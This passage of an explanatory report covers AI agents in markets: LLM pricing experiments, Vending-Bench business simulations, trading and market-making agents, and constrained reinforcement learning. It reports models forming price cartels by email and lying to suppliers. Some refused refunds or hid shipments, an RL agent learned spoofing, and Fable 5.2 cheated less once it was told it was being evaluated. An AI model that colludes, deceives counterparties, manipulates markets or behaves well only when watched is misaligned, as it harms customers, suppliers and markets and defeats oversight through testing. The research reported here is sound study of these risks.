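| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
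| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The Claude and Gemini markets were more collusive than those of Q-learning agents, which reached a profit index of 0.56 with four firms. Most of the runs that settled did so within about 30 periods, or about a month for a shop that reprices daily.

A low profit index does not always mean that firms are competing. In 14 of the 20 runs with GPT agents, profits were low because prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that customers stopped buying. The agents' plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the other firms' prices. As with the two booksellers on Amazon, nothing in this rule brought prices back down to what customers would pay.

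Four of the Gemini markets failed in a simpler way, with all the firms settling at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini agent in the study opened. Each firm earned 0.034 per period, less than half of the 0.082 it would have earned at the Nash price. A firm that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned 0.487, and it would still have come out ahead if its rivals had retaliated by charging the Nash price forever. In their notes, the agents nevertheless called this a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. Only the threat of a long price war, with prices near or below cost, could have made the cut a mistake. A simpler explanation is that the agents stopped experimenting before they found out that a lower price would be more profitable.

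### The leader earns less than its followers

Gemini agents set the highest opening prices and stopped cutting them at a higher level than the other agents did, so they tended to lead prices up. Claude agents always opened at 2.50 and matched their rivals' downward trend for about 30 periods. After that, both models almost stopped reacting to rivals. When a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude 18%.

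The firms that followed collected more of the profit, so a court that looked for the firm that gained most would pick a follower. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, a Gemini firm earns 0.167 per period and a DeepSeek firm 0.197, or 18% more. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, then Claude, Gemini and GPT.

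This looks more like spurious than genuine collusion, because rivals usually did not punish small price cuts, and the cuts were usually profitable. But Lee did not force any agent to make a large cut, which might have drawn a stronger response.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, but chance could easily produce that difference. The market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the single-model average. The evidence that Gemini raises the index in mixed markets is weaker, since neither of its two apparent increases remains significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures. All the results come from one set of instructions and from small models that could do little reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for the developers' best models.

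### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, gives stronger models a much broader job in its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, moves stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent has to keep track of its business over a very long record.

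The newest standings come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), a Chinese news report. Most of the other balances below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Reported | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
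| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |

All of these agents made money, and progress has been fast. Grok 4.3, an earlier model from the developer of Grok 4.7, finished with $35. But the best balance is still only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs once estimated a good strategy could earn. The averages come from five or six runs per model, with margins of error of $1,000 to $2,000 for most of the leaders, so the order of the lower four could easily change.

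Fable 5.2 came twelfth partly because it treated the business as an exam. According to 新智元, it recalled details of the benchmark from a paper. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly, paying 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also lost track of earlier events. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result.

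### Cartels by email and invented quotes

In the Arena version of the simulation, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, but each is scored only on its own balance. In the four games reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three made less than they did when operating alone.

None of these three models joined a price agreement, but earlier models did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Vending Times' *AI models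 collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

An emailed agreement on prices is the kind of collusion that competition law has long prohibited, unlike Q-learning agents' coordination without communication. It is also easier for a firm or an investigator to find because it leaves written evidence.

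False statements to suppliers were more common than cartels in the September tests. Because models often misstate prices by mistake, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's input or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the false price, which saved 35 cents a can.

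Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. It refused most customers' refund requests. Opus 5.5 refused refunds too. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

### Real shops

With real customers, agents have so far shown the opposite weakness of giving too much away. *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025) describes a trial, published in June 2025, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a small vending machine in Anthropic's office and told it to make a profit. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' later account, reports that the first agent handed out goods for free, turned down good deals and hallucinated that it had a body.

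By August 2025, language model agents were running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, while people restocked the machines for a fee. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent at another machine into giving away its entire inventory, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Simulated customers who ask for refunds are a much weaker test of an agent than a group of journalists trying to get free snacks.

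technews reports that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September. High rents and staff wages are part of the reason, and they would burden a human manager too, so the losses alone do not show that the agents manage badly.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer trial, lets agents choose which business to start. In December 2026, it listed websites that agents had started, selling things like same-day funeral programs and overnight translations. Together, eight of them had made 11 sales and lost $1,142. These are early figures for new businesses, but they are far below the simulated profits.

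### Does the instruction to maximize profit explain the conduct?

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance." A model that takes this literally has a reason to lie whenever lying lowers its costs, and no stated reason to be honest. This is the problem of a badly specified reward described in the first section, except that the owner now writes the reward in words.

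The profit instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because models with the same goal behaved very differently. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game. Opus 5.5 faced different opponents, but it considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned more than GPT-6 Sol, which did. The agent in Anthropic's office was also told to make a profit, but it gave its goods away. How a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as the goal the shop owner gives it. To measure the effect of the goal itself, researchers would have to run the same model with and without the profit instruction.

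Good conduct in a simulation may also depend on the model recognizing that it is in one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The task was not a business simulation, and peralice calls the results tentative. Still, Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench as a test without being told, so good conduct there would be weak evidence of how it would treat real suppliers.

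In a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, summarized by Lee, instructions prohibiting collusion did not reduce it on their own, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs of agents chose how much of two products to sell, in a market where earlier language models had learned to divide the products between themselves. The researchers did 90 runs under each of three conditions: no rule, instructions that prohibited collusion, and outside enforcement.

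One possible reason is that the agents did not recognize their behavior as collusion. In this market each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival, so dropping the other product looks like ordinary good business. A ban on lying to suppliers is easier to understand, and newer models may follow it better, but a firm does not have to rely on that. Ordinary software could check every price an agent cites in an email against the firm's own invoices and hold back the message if a price does not match.

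## Trading agents: execution, market making and manipulation

Researchers train agents for three main tasks in financial markets. In execution, an agent buys or sells a large block of shares before a deadline while trying not to move the price too much. In market making, it continuously quotes a bid, the price at which it will buy, and a higher ask, the price at which it will sell. It earns the difference, called the spread. In portfolio choice, it decides how much money to hold in each asset.

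For portfolio choice, the state is the current holdings plus market data, the action is a new set of holdings, and the reward is usually the return minus trading costs and a penalty for risk. This reward depends mostly on luck. If a strategy beats the market by an average of 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average gain reaches twice its standard error only after 225 years. Execution gives an agent much faster feedback, because each sale ends within minutes or hours.

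### Selling before a deadline

Shares trade through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. In one snapshot of NVIDIA's book, sellers offered 713 shares at $27.22 and another 1,640 at $27.27. A buyer who took all 2,353 shares at once would pay about $27.25 per share on average and leave only more expensive offers. This effect of an order on the price is called market impact. Spreading the order over time reduces the impact, but the price may move against the trader in the meantime.

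*Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) describes the first large-scale application of reinforcement learning to trade execution. The agent must sell a set number of shares by a deadline. Its state is the time left, the number of shares left and a few market variables, such as the current spread. Its action is the price at which it offers all its remaining shares, which replaces its previous offer. Its reward is the money received, compared with what the shares would have fetched at the midpoint between bid and ask at the start. At the deadline, the agent sells whatever is left at any price it can get.

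The deadline makes learning easier. At the last moment, the agent has only one possible action, so the cost of that action is easy to calculate. The algorithm then finds the best action one step earlier and works backward to the start. At each recorded moment, it tries every action with every possible number of remaining shares, so it needs no random exploration.

Nevmyvaka and colleagues trained the agent on a year of Nasdaq data for Amazon, NVIDIA and Qualcomm and tested it on the next six months. It sold 5,000 or 10,000 shares in two or eight minutes. Using only the time and shares left, it cut trading costs by 27% to 36% compared with a simple strategy that picks one price, waits, and sells the rest at the deadline. Adding three market variables cut costs by a further 13%. The imbalance between buy and sell orders helped to predict costs, but using it barely reduced them because the best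 action was the same whatever the imbalance.

### Why replayed prices mislead

Nevmyvaka and colleagues trained the agent on the assumption that its orders did not change the market. After each simulated trade, the agent moved to the next order book in the historical record. A buyer in the NVIDIA example could therefore buy the 713 cheapest shares and find them on sale again a moment later.

The test partly corrected this error, because the agent's trades had a lasting effect on the simulated book. But the other traders in the simulation still placed their historical orders, whereas real traders who notice a large seller may lower their bids or sell first. The error is probably small for a few thousand shares of a heavily traded stock, but it grows with order size, so a backtest is least reliable for the large orders that most need careful execution.

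Agents can instead train in a market of simulated traders. *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) presents a simulator in which the agents' own orders determine prices. This lets the simulator represent market impact properly, but the results depend on whether the simulated traders behave like real ones.

### What firms use in 2026

Public documents give only a rough picture of how AI is used in live trading. Finance has long used statistics and machine learning, but more advanced AI in financial markets "remains relatively nascent", according to *AI in Trading*, a February 2026 review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that sets standards for wholesale markets. The trade publication The Full FX summed up the review in the headline of *AI in Markets* as "Embedded, but not Autonomous".

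Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning. They also write that hedge funds often train execution agents in simulated markets before using them live. Neither example includes a measured gain, so neither can be compared with the results of DiDi's or Amazon's field trials.

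Reports on trading sometimes use "AI agent" for software that may only carry out a client's instructions, without learning from the profits of its trades. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* counts at least ten brokers and software vendors that connected such agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026.

### Two sellers with the same deadline

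Suppose two agents each have to sell ten shares over two rounds. Each share an agent sells lowers the price it gets for all its shares in that round by 2 cents. Each share that either agent sells in the first round also lowers the second-round price by 1 cent for both. The table shows how much each agent loses compared with selling everything at the starting price.

| A's first-round sales | B's first-round sales | A's cost (cents) | B's cost (cents) |
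|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | 5 | 148 | 155 |
| 6 | 6 | 152 | 152 |

Selling evenly is best for the pair, but each agent gains by selling early, before the other pushes the price down. The last row shows the Nash equilibrium. Two agents that kept to the even schedule would in effect be charging the monopoly price, at the expense of their buyers.

In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), Macrì and Lillo found that two deep learning agents could move away from the Nash schedule and toward the even schedule. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), Koulouris and Campajola looked for the cause. Deep Q-networks given the current price stayed close to the Nash schedule. When the agents were also given recent prices and their own past orders, they beat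 the Nash result much more often and for longer, though they did not reach the even schedule.

Memory therefore matters here, as in the pricing experiments. Koulouris and Campajola also warn that the Nash schedule depends on whether the model assumes that a rival's order immediately lowers the price an agent receives or does so only from the next round. A researcher who uses the wrong version as a benchmark could mistake competition for collusion.

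### Informed traders who hold back

Dou and colleagues study a market in which a few informed traders know what an asset is worth in each period and place orders. Noise traders buy or sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. Information-insensitive investors buy more when the price is lower, whatever the news.

An informed trader earns the gap between value and price on each unit. Suppose the asset is worth 12 more than usual, and each unit that the informed traders buy raises the price by 1. If there are two of them, their profits are as follows:

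| A buys | B buys | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each trader buys four units. Buying three each gives the highest joint profit, but then either trader could gain by buying more. Buying three each also makes the price less accurate, because it reflects only 6 of the 12 points of good news instead of 8.

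Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning agents that know the asset's current value and remember the last period's price and value. In a market with little noise and many information-insensitive investors, two agents reached a profit index of about 0.75. This raised their profits by only about 10%, because even a perfect cartel gains little in such a market (12.5% over the Nash profit in the example).

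The agents reached this result in stages. While both were choosing at random, large orders looked best. Once both regularly placed large orders, profits fell, and the agents lowered their estimates of what large orders would earn. Through occasional random trials, they then learned that small orders earned more after moderate price moves. When both placed small orders, the price again moved moderately, so the situation recurred. After a large price move, large orders still looked best, which served as a punishment.

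To test for punishment, the researchers added unexpected noise orders that moved the price against the trained agents. A shock equal to about 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect on average. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading, which lasted about two periods. The agents follow a price trigger, meaning they react once the price passes a threshold, whoever caused the move. When they removed the last price from the agents' memory, the researchers found that the profit index fell to zero.

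That is stronger evidence for punishment than most pricing experiments provide. The numerical checks found the agents' strategies close to a Nash equilibrium, but they covered only local changes to those strategies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit of pricing agents found large gains from longer plans, and trading agents could have similar gains available.

When prices are very noisy, an agent can infer little from the last price about what the other agent did, and the trigger stops working. The agents still earned more than the competitive profit because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose noise traders randomly move the price up or down by 10. If both agents buy four units, each earns either −24 or 56, and 16 on average. After a bad result, an agent lowers its estimate for large orders and avoids them, so it doesn't find out that it was unlucky. After a good result, it places more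 large orders, and further experience corrects the estimate. The bias affects small orders less because their profits vary less. Both agents therefore learn to trade too little, which happens to benefit them both.

In this case, when the researchers forced one agent to place a larger order, that agent made more money and the other did not react. This is spurious collusion, in the terms used for pricing agents. Dou and colleagues call the two routes to collusion "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

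| | Price trigger | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| More noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Agents value future profit more | More collusion | Little change |
| More informed traders | Less collusion, from four traders up | Less collusion |

By either route, more collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, so orders of a given size moved the price more. The information-insensitive investors bore nearly all the losses when there was little noise. With more noise, they bore about four-fifths and the noise traders bore the rest.

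One possible remedy, limiting an agent's memory, would make the price trigger harder to learn, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the bias. It is also uncertain how large the problem would be in practice. The agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade per second during US market hours, even 20 million periods would take more than three years. Training in simulation would be faster but, as with pricing agents, the agents might stop colluding when paired with agents they had not trained with.

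Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the study itself rules out any agreement or intent. That is a fair point about the word and much of the law, but it doesn't explain the extra profit, because the Nash benchmark already accounts for the fact that informed traders always hold back somewhat to avoid moving the price against themselves. In Fortune (2025), Dou points out that securities regulators also want competitive and efficient markets, and less accurate prices matter for that goal even without an agreement.

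### Market makers and the size of a tick

Studies of market makers disagree about whether learning agents collude. Rama Cont and Wei Xiong trained competing dealers with deep reinforcement learning and found spreads above the competitive level. Álvaro Cartea and co-authors also found tacit collusion, but it depended on the tick size, the smallest amount by which a quote can change.

A large tick makes undercutting expensive, as widely spaced prices probably did in Klein's experiment. Suppose two market makers share all orders equally and earn 2 cents a share. If the tick is 1 cent, a market maker that undercuts the other by one tick gets twice as many orders at half the margin and gains nothing. If the tick is a tenth of a cent, the undercutting market maker keeps a margin of 1.9 cents and nearly doubles its profit.

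In *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, Onger and Foscari (2026) prove a related result for agents whose regret shrinks toward zero, with regret measured essentially as in Hartline and colleagues' pricing audit. As the tick size gets smaller, these agents' average behavior approaches competitive quotes. The proof requires a technical condition on how the asset's value varies, and it does not cover ordinary Q-learning.

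Their model also shows why a wide spread is weak evidence of collusion. Suppose an asset's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110, and the customer knows it but the market makers do not. The customer buys when the value is above the midpoint of the quotes and sells when it is below. When a market maker sells, the asset is worth 105 on average, so it must charge 105 to break even. By the same reasoning, it can pay only 95 when it buys. If the range widens to between 80 and 120, the competitive spread doubles from 10 to 20. An investigator would have to allow for this volatility before blaming the algorithms.

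Even spreads above the competitive level may have another cause. *Algorithmic Market Making* (Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks, 2025) attributes them to Q-learning agents avoiding losses when the asset's value is uncertain. This resembles the biased learning of Dou and colleagues' traders, in which bad luck also discourages agents from competing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) reports competition without collusion among market makers trained alongside an adversary that changes market conditions but does not trade.

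Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, gave one market maker an increasingly accurate signal about the next price move. The better-informed maker can avoid losing trades and leave them to its rivals, so in theory the rivals should widen their spreads to protect themselves. They never did so in markets with two, three or four makers. Their average spread barely changed when competition for orders was weak, and they narrowed it to keep up with the informed maker when competition was strong.

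They adapted by shifting their quotes up or down instead. When the signal was perfect, a fixed quote earned 24.2 points less than the learned policy. Adding a rule to widen the spread reduced the shortfall only to 18.2, while adding a rule to follow the informed maker's direction reduced it to 4.5. The distribution of profits changed a great deal while spreads stayed nearly the same, so a regulator that monitored only spreads would miss the change. However, the model fixes the total amount of loss-making flow, so a market in which customers also became better informed could behave differently.

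### Learning to manipulate

A trader can also profit by misleading others. In spoofing, a trader who wants to sell places large buy orders that it intends to cancel. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The spoofer sells to them and cancels its buy orders. US law bans spoofing, but a reward that counts only trading profit doesn't penalize it.

Nevmyvaka and colleagues' agent could not have learned to spoof because it could place orders only on the side it had to trade, and the recorded traders did not react to its orders. A more realistic simulator, in which other traders respond, removes the second obstacle, so an agent can learn manipulation.

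David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) showed that a reinforcement learning agent can discover spoofing by itself when profit is its only goal. Byrd first trained a program to recognize spoofing by a scripted trader in a simulated market, then replaced the scripted trader with the learning agent. When Byrd used the recognizer to alter the agent's rewards and choices, the agent stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one. The weakness of this method is that the recognizer learns from known examples, so training against it can reward forms of manipulation that it misses. Forbidding an execution agent to place orders on the opposite side of the market from its trade is cruder but harder to get around. A market maker cannot work under that rule, because it has to quote on both sides.

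Regulators have begun to plan for manipulation that nobody intended. According to Mondaq, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warns in a 2026 report that interacting agents might spoof, collude or run pump-and-dump schemes (inflating a price and then selling) without human involvement in the execution. A-Team Insight explains that existing surveillance looks for identifiable people, their communications and their intent. The FCA's examples are hypothetical, though, and Byrd's experiment shows only that an agent can learn to spoof in one simulated market.

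### When similar agents sell together

Agents with similar training data and goals may also sell at the same time and turn a small fall into a crash. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI-based strategies could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that a UK parliamentary committee listed behavior in AI-driven trading among its concerns and criticized the "wait-and-see" approach of the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury.

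This can happen even when agents share no flaw. In the two-round example above, each of two competing sellers sold six of its ten shares in the first round. With three sellers, the equilibrium is 7.5 shares each in that round, and with four, each sells all ten. Each seller is responding sensibly to the others, so better training would not slow the selling. Agents that had learned to collude would sell more evenly across the rounds, which would hurt buyers but might make a sudden fall less likely.

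This is why Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough. Dou and colleagues simulate agents together but leave crashes to future work. The evidence that learning agents would make crashes worse is therefore mostly theoretical.

In the best-known crash involving trading programs, on May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 9% from the previous day's close, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. No learning agent is known to have been involved. US regulators traced the trigger to one investment fund's program for selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly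 resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

An agent rewarded for the price it gets would have had a reason to sell more slowly that day if its training had included similar days. But Nevmyvaka and colleagues' agent also had to sell everything by its deadline, whatever the price. A firm that kept this rule during a crash would add to the selling, however well its agent had learned to trade before the deadline.

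## Constraint violation: budgets, capacity and physical limits

The execution agent in the last section never missed its deadline, because its designers made it sell whatever was left at the final moment. Budgets, warehouse capacities and temperature limits are usually harder to build in, and an agent may break them more often as it improves. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to run a simulated power grid as cheaply as possible. As its costs fell during training, overloaded lines and shortages of reserve power became more common.

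### Why a penalty can make violation worthwhile

The obvious remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every violation, fails whenever the agent earns more than the penalty by breaking the limit. Suppose an advertiser has a daily budget of 100, and the agent loses 1 for each unit it overspends. On an ordinary day, each extra unit spent on advertising brings in a net profit of 0.50, so the agent stops at 100. During a holiday sale, each extra unit brings in a net profit of 3, so the agent gains 2 on every unit it overspends and keeps spending.

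A penalty of 5 would work on both days, but a heavy penalty can stop an agent from learning its task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a safe area. The robot violated this limit a huge number of times when the penalty weight was 1, while a weight of 5 prevented violations but the robot never learned to earn any reward. A value in between may work, but it would probably not suit a different robot, or an advertiser in a different season.

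### What a limit can mean

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. It adds one or more costs to the ordinary problem, each with its own limit, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy:

expected total cost ≤ limit

A cost can be anything the firm wants to cap, such as money spent or minutes above a certain temperature. Costs are often discounted like rewards, which is awkward for a budget because money spent later uses up just as much of it. If an agent bids every quarter of an hour with a discount factor of 0.99, a unit of money spent at the end of the day counts as only 0.38 of a unit spent at the start.

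The word "expected" causes more trouble. Suppose the advertising agent spends 50 on half of all days and 150 on the other half.

| Type of limit | Condition | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Mean daily spending is at most 100 | Yes, exactly |
| With high probability | Spending exceeds 100 on at most 5% of days | No, it does so on 50% |
| Always | Spending never exceeds 100 on any day | No |

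Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a limit. A limit on average spending is enough for an advertiser that cares about its total over the year, but not for one whose bank refuses payments above 100 a day. Physical limits usually have to hold at every step, because equipment damaged by overheating in the afternoon stays damaged even if the night is cool.

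A limit on probability also has to specify a period. If the chance of overheating is 1% in each five-minute step, and the 288 steps in a day are independent, about 94% of days will include at least one violation. Capping the expected number of violations can control this, because the chance of at least one violation can never be larger than that number. A cap of 0.05 a day therefore keeps the share of days with a violation at or below 5%, but it may be much stricter than necessary. If violations come in runs of ten, a 5% chance of a day with violations means 0.5 expected violations a day, ten times the cap. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that an average limit can imply a limit on probability but that the two are not equivalent.

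The worst cases can be far worse than the average. *Saute RL* (2022) tested agents on a simulated driving task. Those trained with constrained policy optimization, which limits the average safety cost, had a mean cost of 16.75, but the cost was 53 or more in about one run in ten and at least 73 in one in a hundred. The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. Its mean cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of runs had no cost at all. Its average task score was about 3% lower than that of constrained policy optimization.

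### A price on violations

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty with one that adjusts during training. The agent maximizes its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is a multiplier that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of violation. After each round of training, the algorithm changes the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (average cost − limit))

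Suppose the advertising agent spends 150 − 50λ when the price is λ. With a limit of 100, the right price is 1. If λ starts at 0, the agent's spending depends on the learning rate α:

| Round | Spending with α = 0.03 | Spending with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 75 | 125 |
| 3 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 106.3 |

With the faster rate, the first correction overshoots and spending swings above and below 100 before it settles. The slower rate avoids the swings, but the agent is over budget in every round. At a rate of 0.05, spending would alternate between 150 and 25 forever.

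A real agent also takes time to respond to a new price, which makes the swings worse. The price keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes down to the limit, and the cost then falls too far. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares this to a controller that reacts only to accumulated past errors. It added two terms to the price, one for the current excess and one for how fast the cost is changing, and reduced the overshoot in simulated tasks. However, *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this version and an ordinary Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after a lot of tuning.

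*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that a more elaborate controller reduces the swings further, also only in simulation. The problem is still common, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it broadly recognized. It gets worse when a neural network sets a separate penalty weight for each state, partly because the network may also assign high weights to safe states that resemble dangerous ones.

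The basic method guarantees only that the final policy will meet the limit on average, and only if training converges. This may be enough for an agent that trains in a simulator and then stops learning, but it is a poor fit for one that learns while spending real money. Starting with a very high penalty for breaking the limit only partly solves this. When Achiam and colleagues started the penalty at 1,000 in their simplest tasks, the agents stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. They also point out that after the penalty has fallen, an agent may find a new way to earn reward by breaking the limit before the penalty can rise again. Their four-legged robot roughly met its limit until it learned to run, and then its violations rose sharply.

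### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization to keep every policy along the way close to the limit. Each update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its reward and cost.
2. Use these data to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect both.
3. Choose the change with the highest estimated reward, as long as the estimated cost is within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one.

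If no such change exists, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces the cost. The method also applies a penalty to the cost, but it recalculates the penalty's weight for every update, so the weight is never out of date.

The estimates in the second step are reliable only for small changes. The theorem behind the method bounds the damage if they are wrong:

expected cost of the new policy ≤ limit + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

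Here δ is the largest permitted difference between the old and new policies, and γ is the discount factor. ε is the largest expected change in total cost, across all states, from making one choice under the new policy and then returning to the old one. With δ = 0.01, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the cost could exceed the limit by up to about 13. With γ = 0.99, it could exceed it by up to about 1,400, so the guarantee is too loose to help a firm with a budget of 100.

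The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves the third step exactly, but the practical version uses approximations and a limited sample of data. In the experiments, it did far better than the worst case, and the simulated robots' average costs stayed close to their limits for most of training. The limits still apply only to the average, so an agent that spends 50 or 150 with equal chance would meet a limit of 100.

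### Violation rates on a simulated power grid

Pan and colleagues tested a Lagrangian agent on a problem closer to business. In one of their tasks, a grid operator decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run and how much power each should produce, with demand based on British data. The operator must not overload any transmission line and must keep enough spare capacity in reserve. They trained one agent by ordinary proximal policy optimization to minimize cost alone, and another with Lagrangian penalties on both kinds of violation. They compared these agents with two fixed rules, one that switches on the cheapest generators first and ignores the line limits, and one that keeps every generator on.

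| Policy | Cost per day | Half-hours with an overloaded line | Half-hours short of reserve | Overloads if lines can carry 15% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-only agent | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 7.3% | 49.3% |
| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 1.0% | 33.7% |
| Lagrangian agent | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 0% | 15.6% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 0% | 5.0% |

The limit for both kinds of violation was zero, and no policy met it. The Lagrangian agent eliminated reserve shortages and cut overloads by five-sixths compared with the cost-only agent, but it still overloaded a line in almost three half-hour periods a day. It also cost more than twice as much to run. The cost-only agent appeared to save money over the cheapest-first rule, but it caused nearly three times as many overloads. A firm that looked only at the reward would therefore have picked the most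 dangerous policy.

The last column shows that the agent's overload rate more than doubled when the researchers reduced the capacity of the lines after training. This happened because the penalty for violations adjusts only during training, so it could not rise in response.

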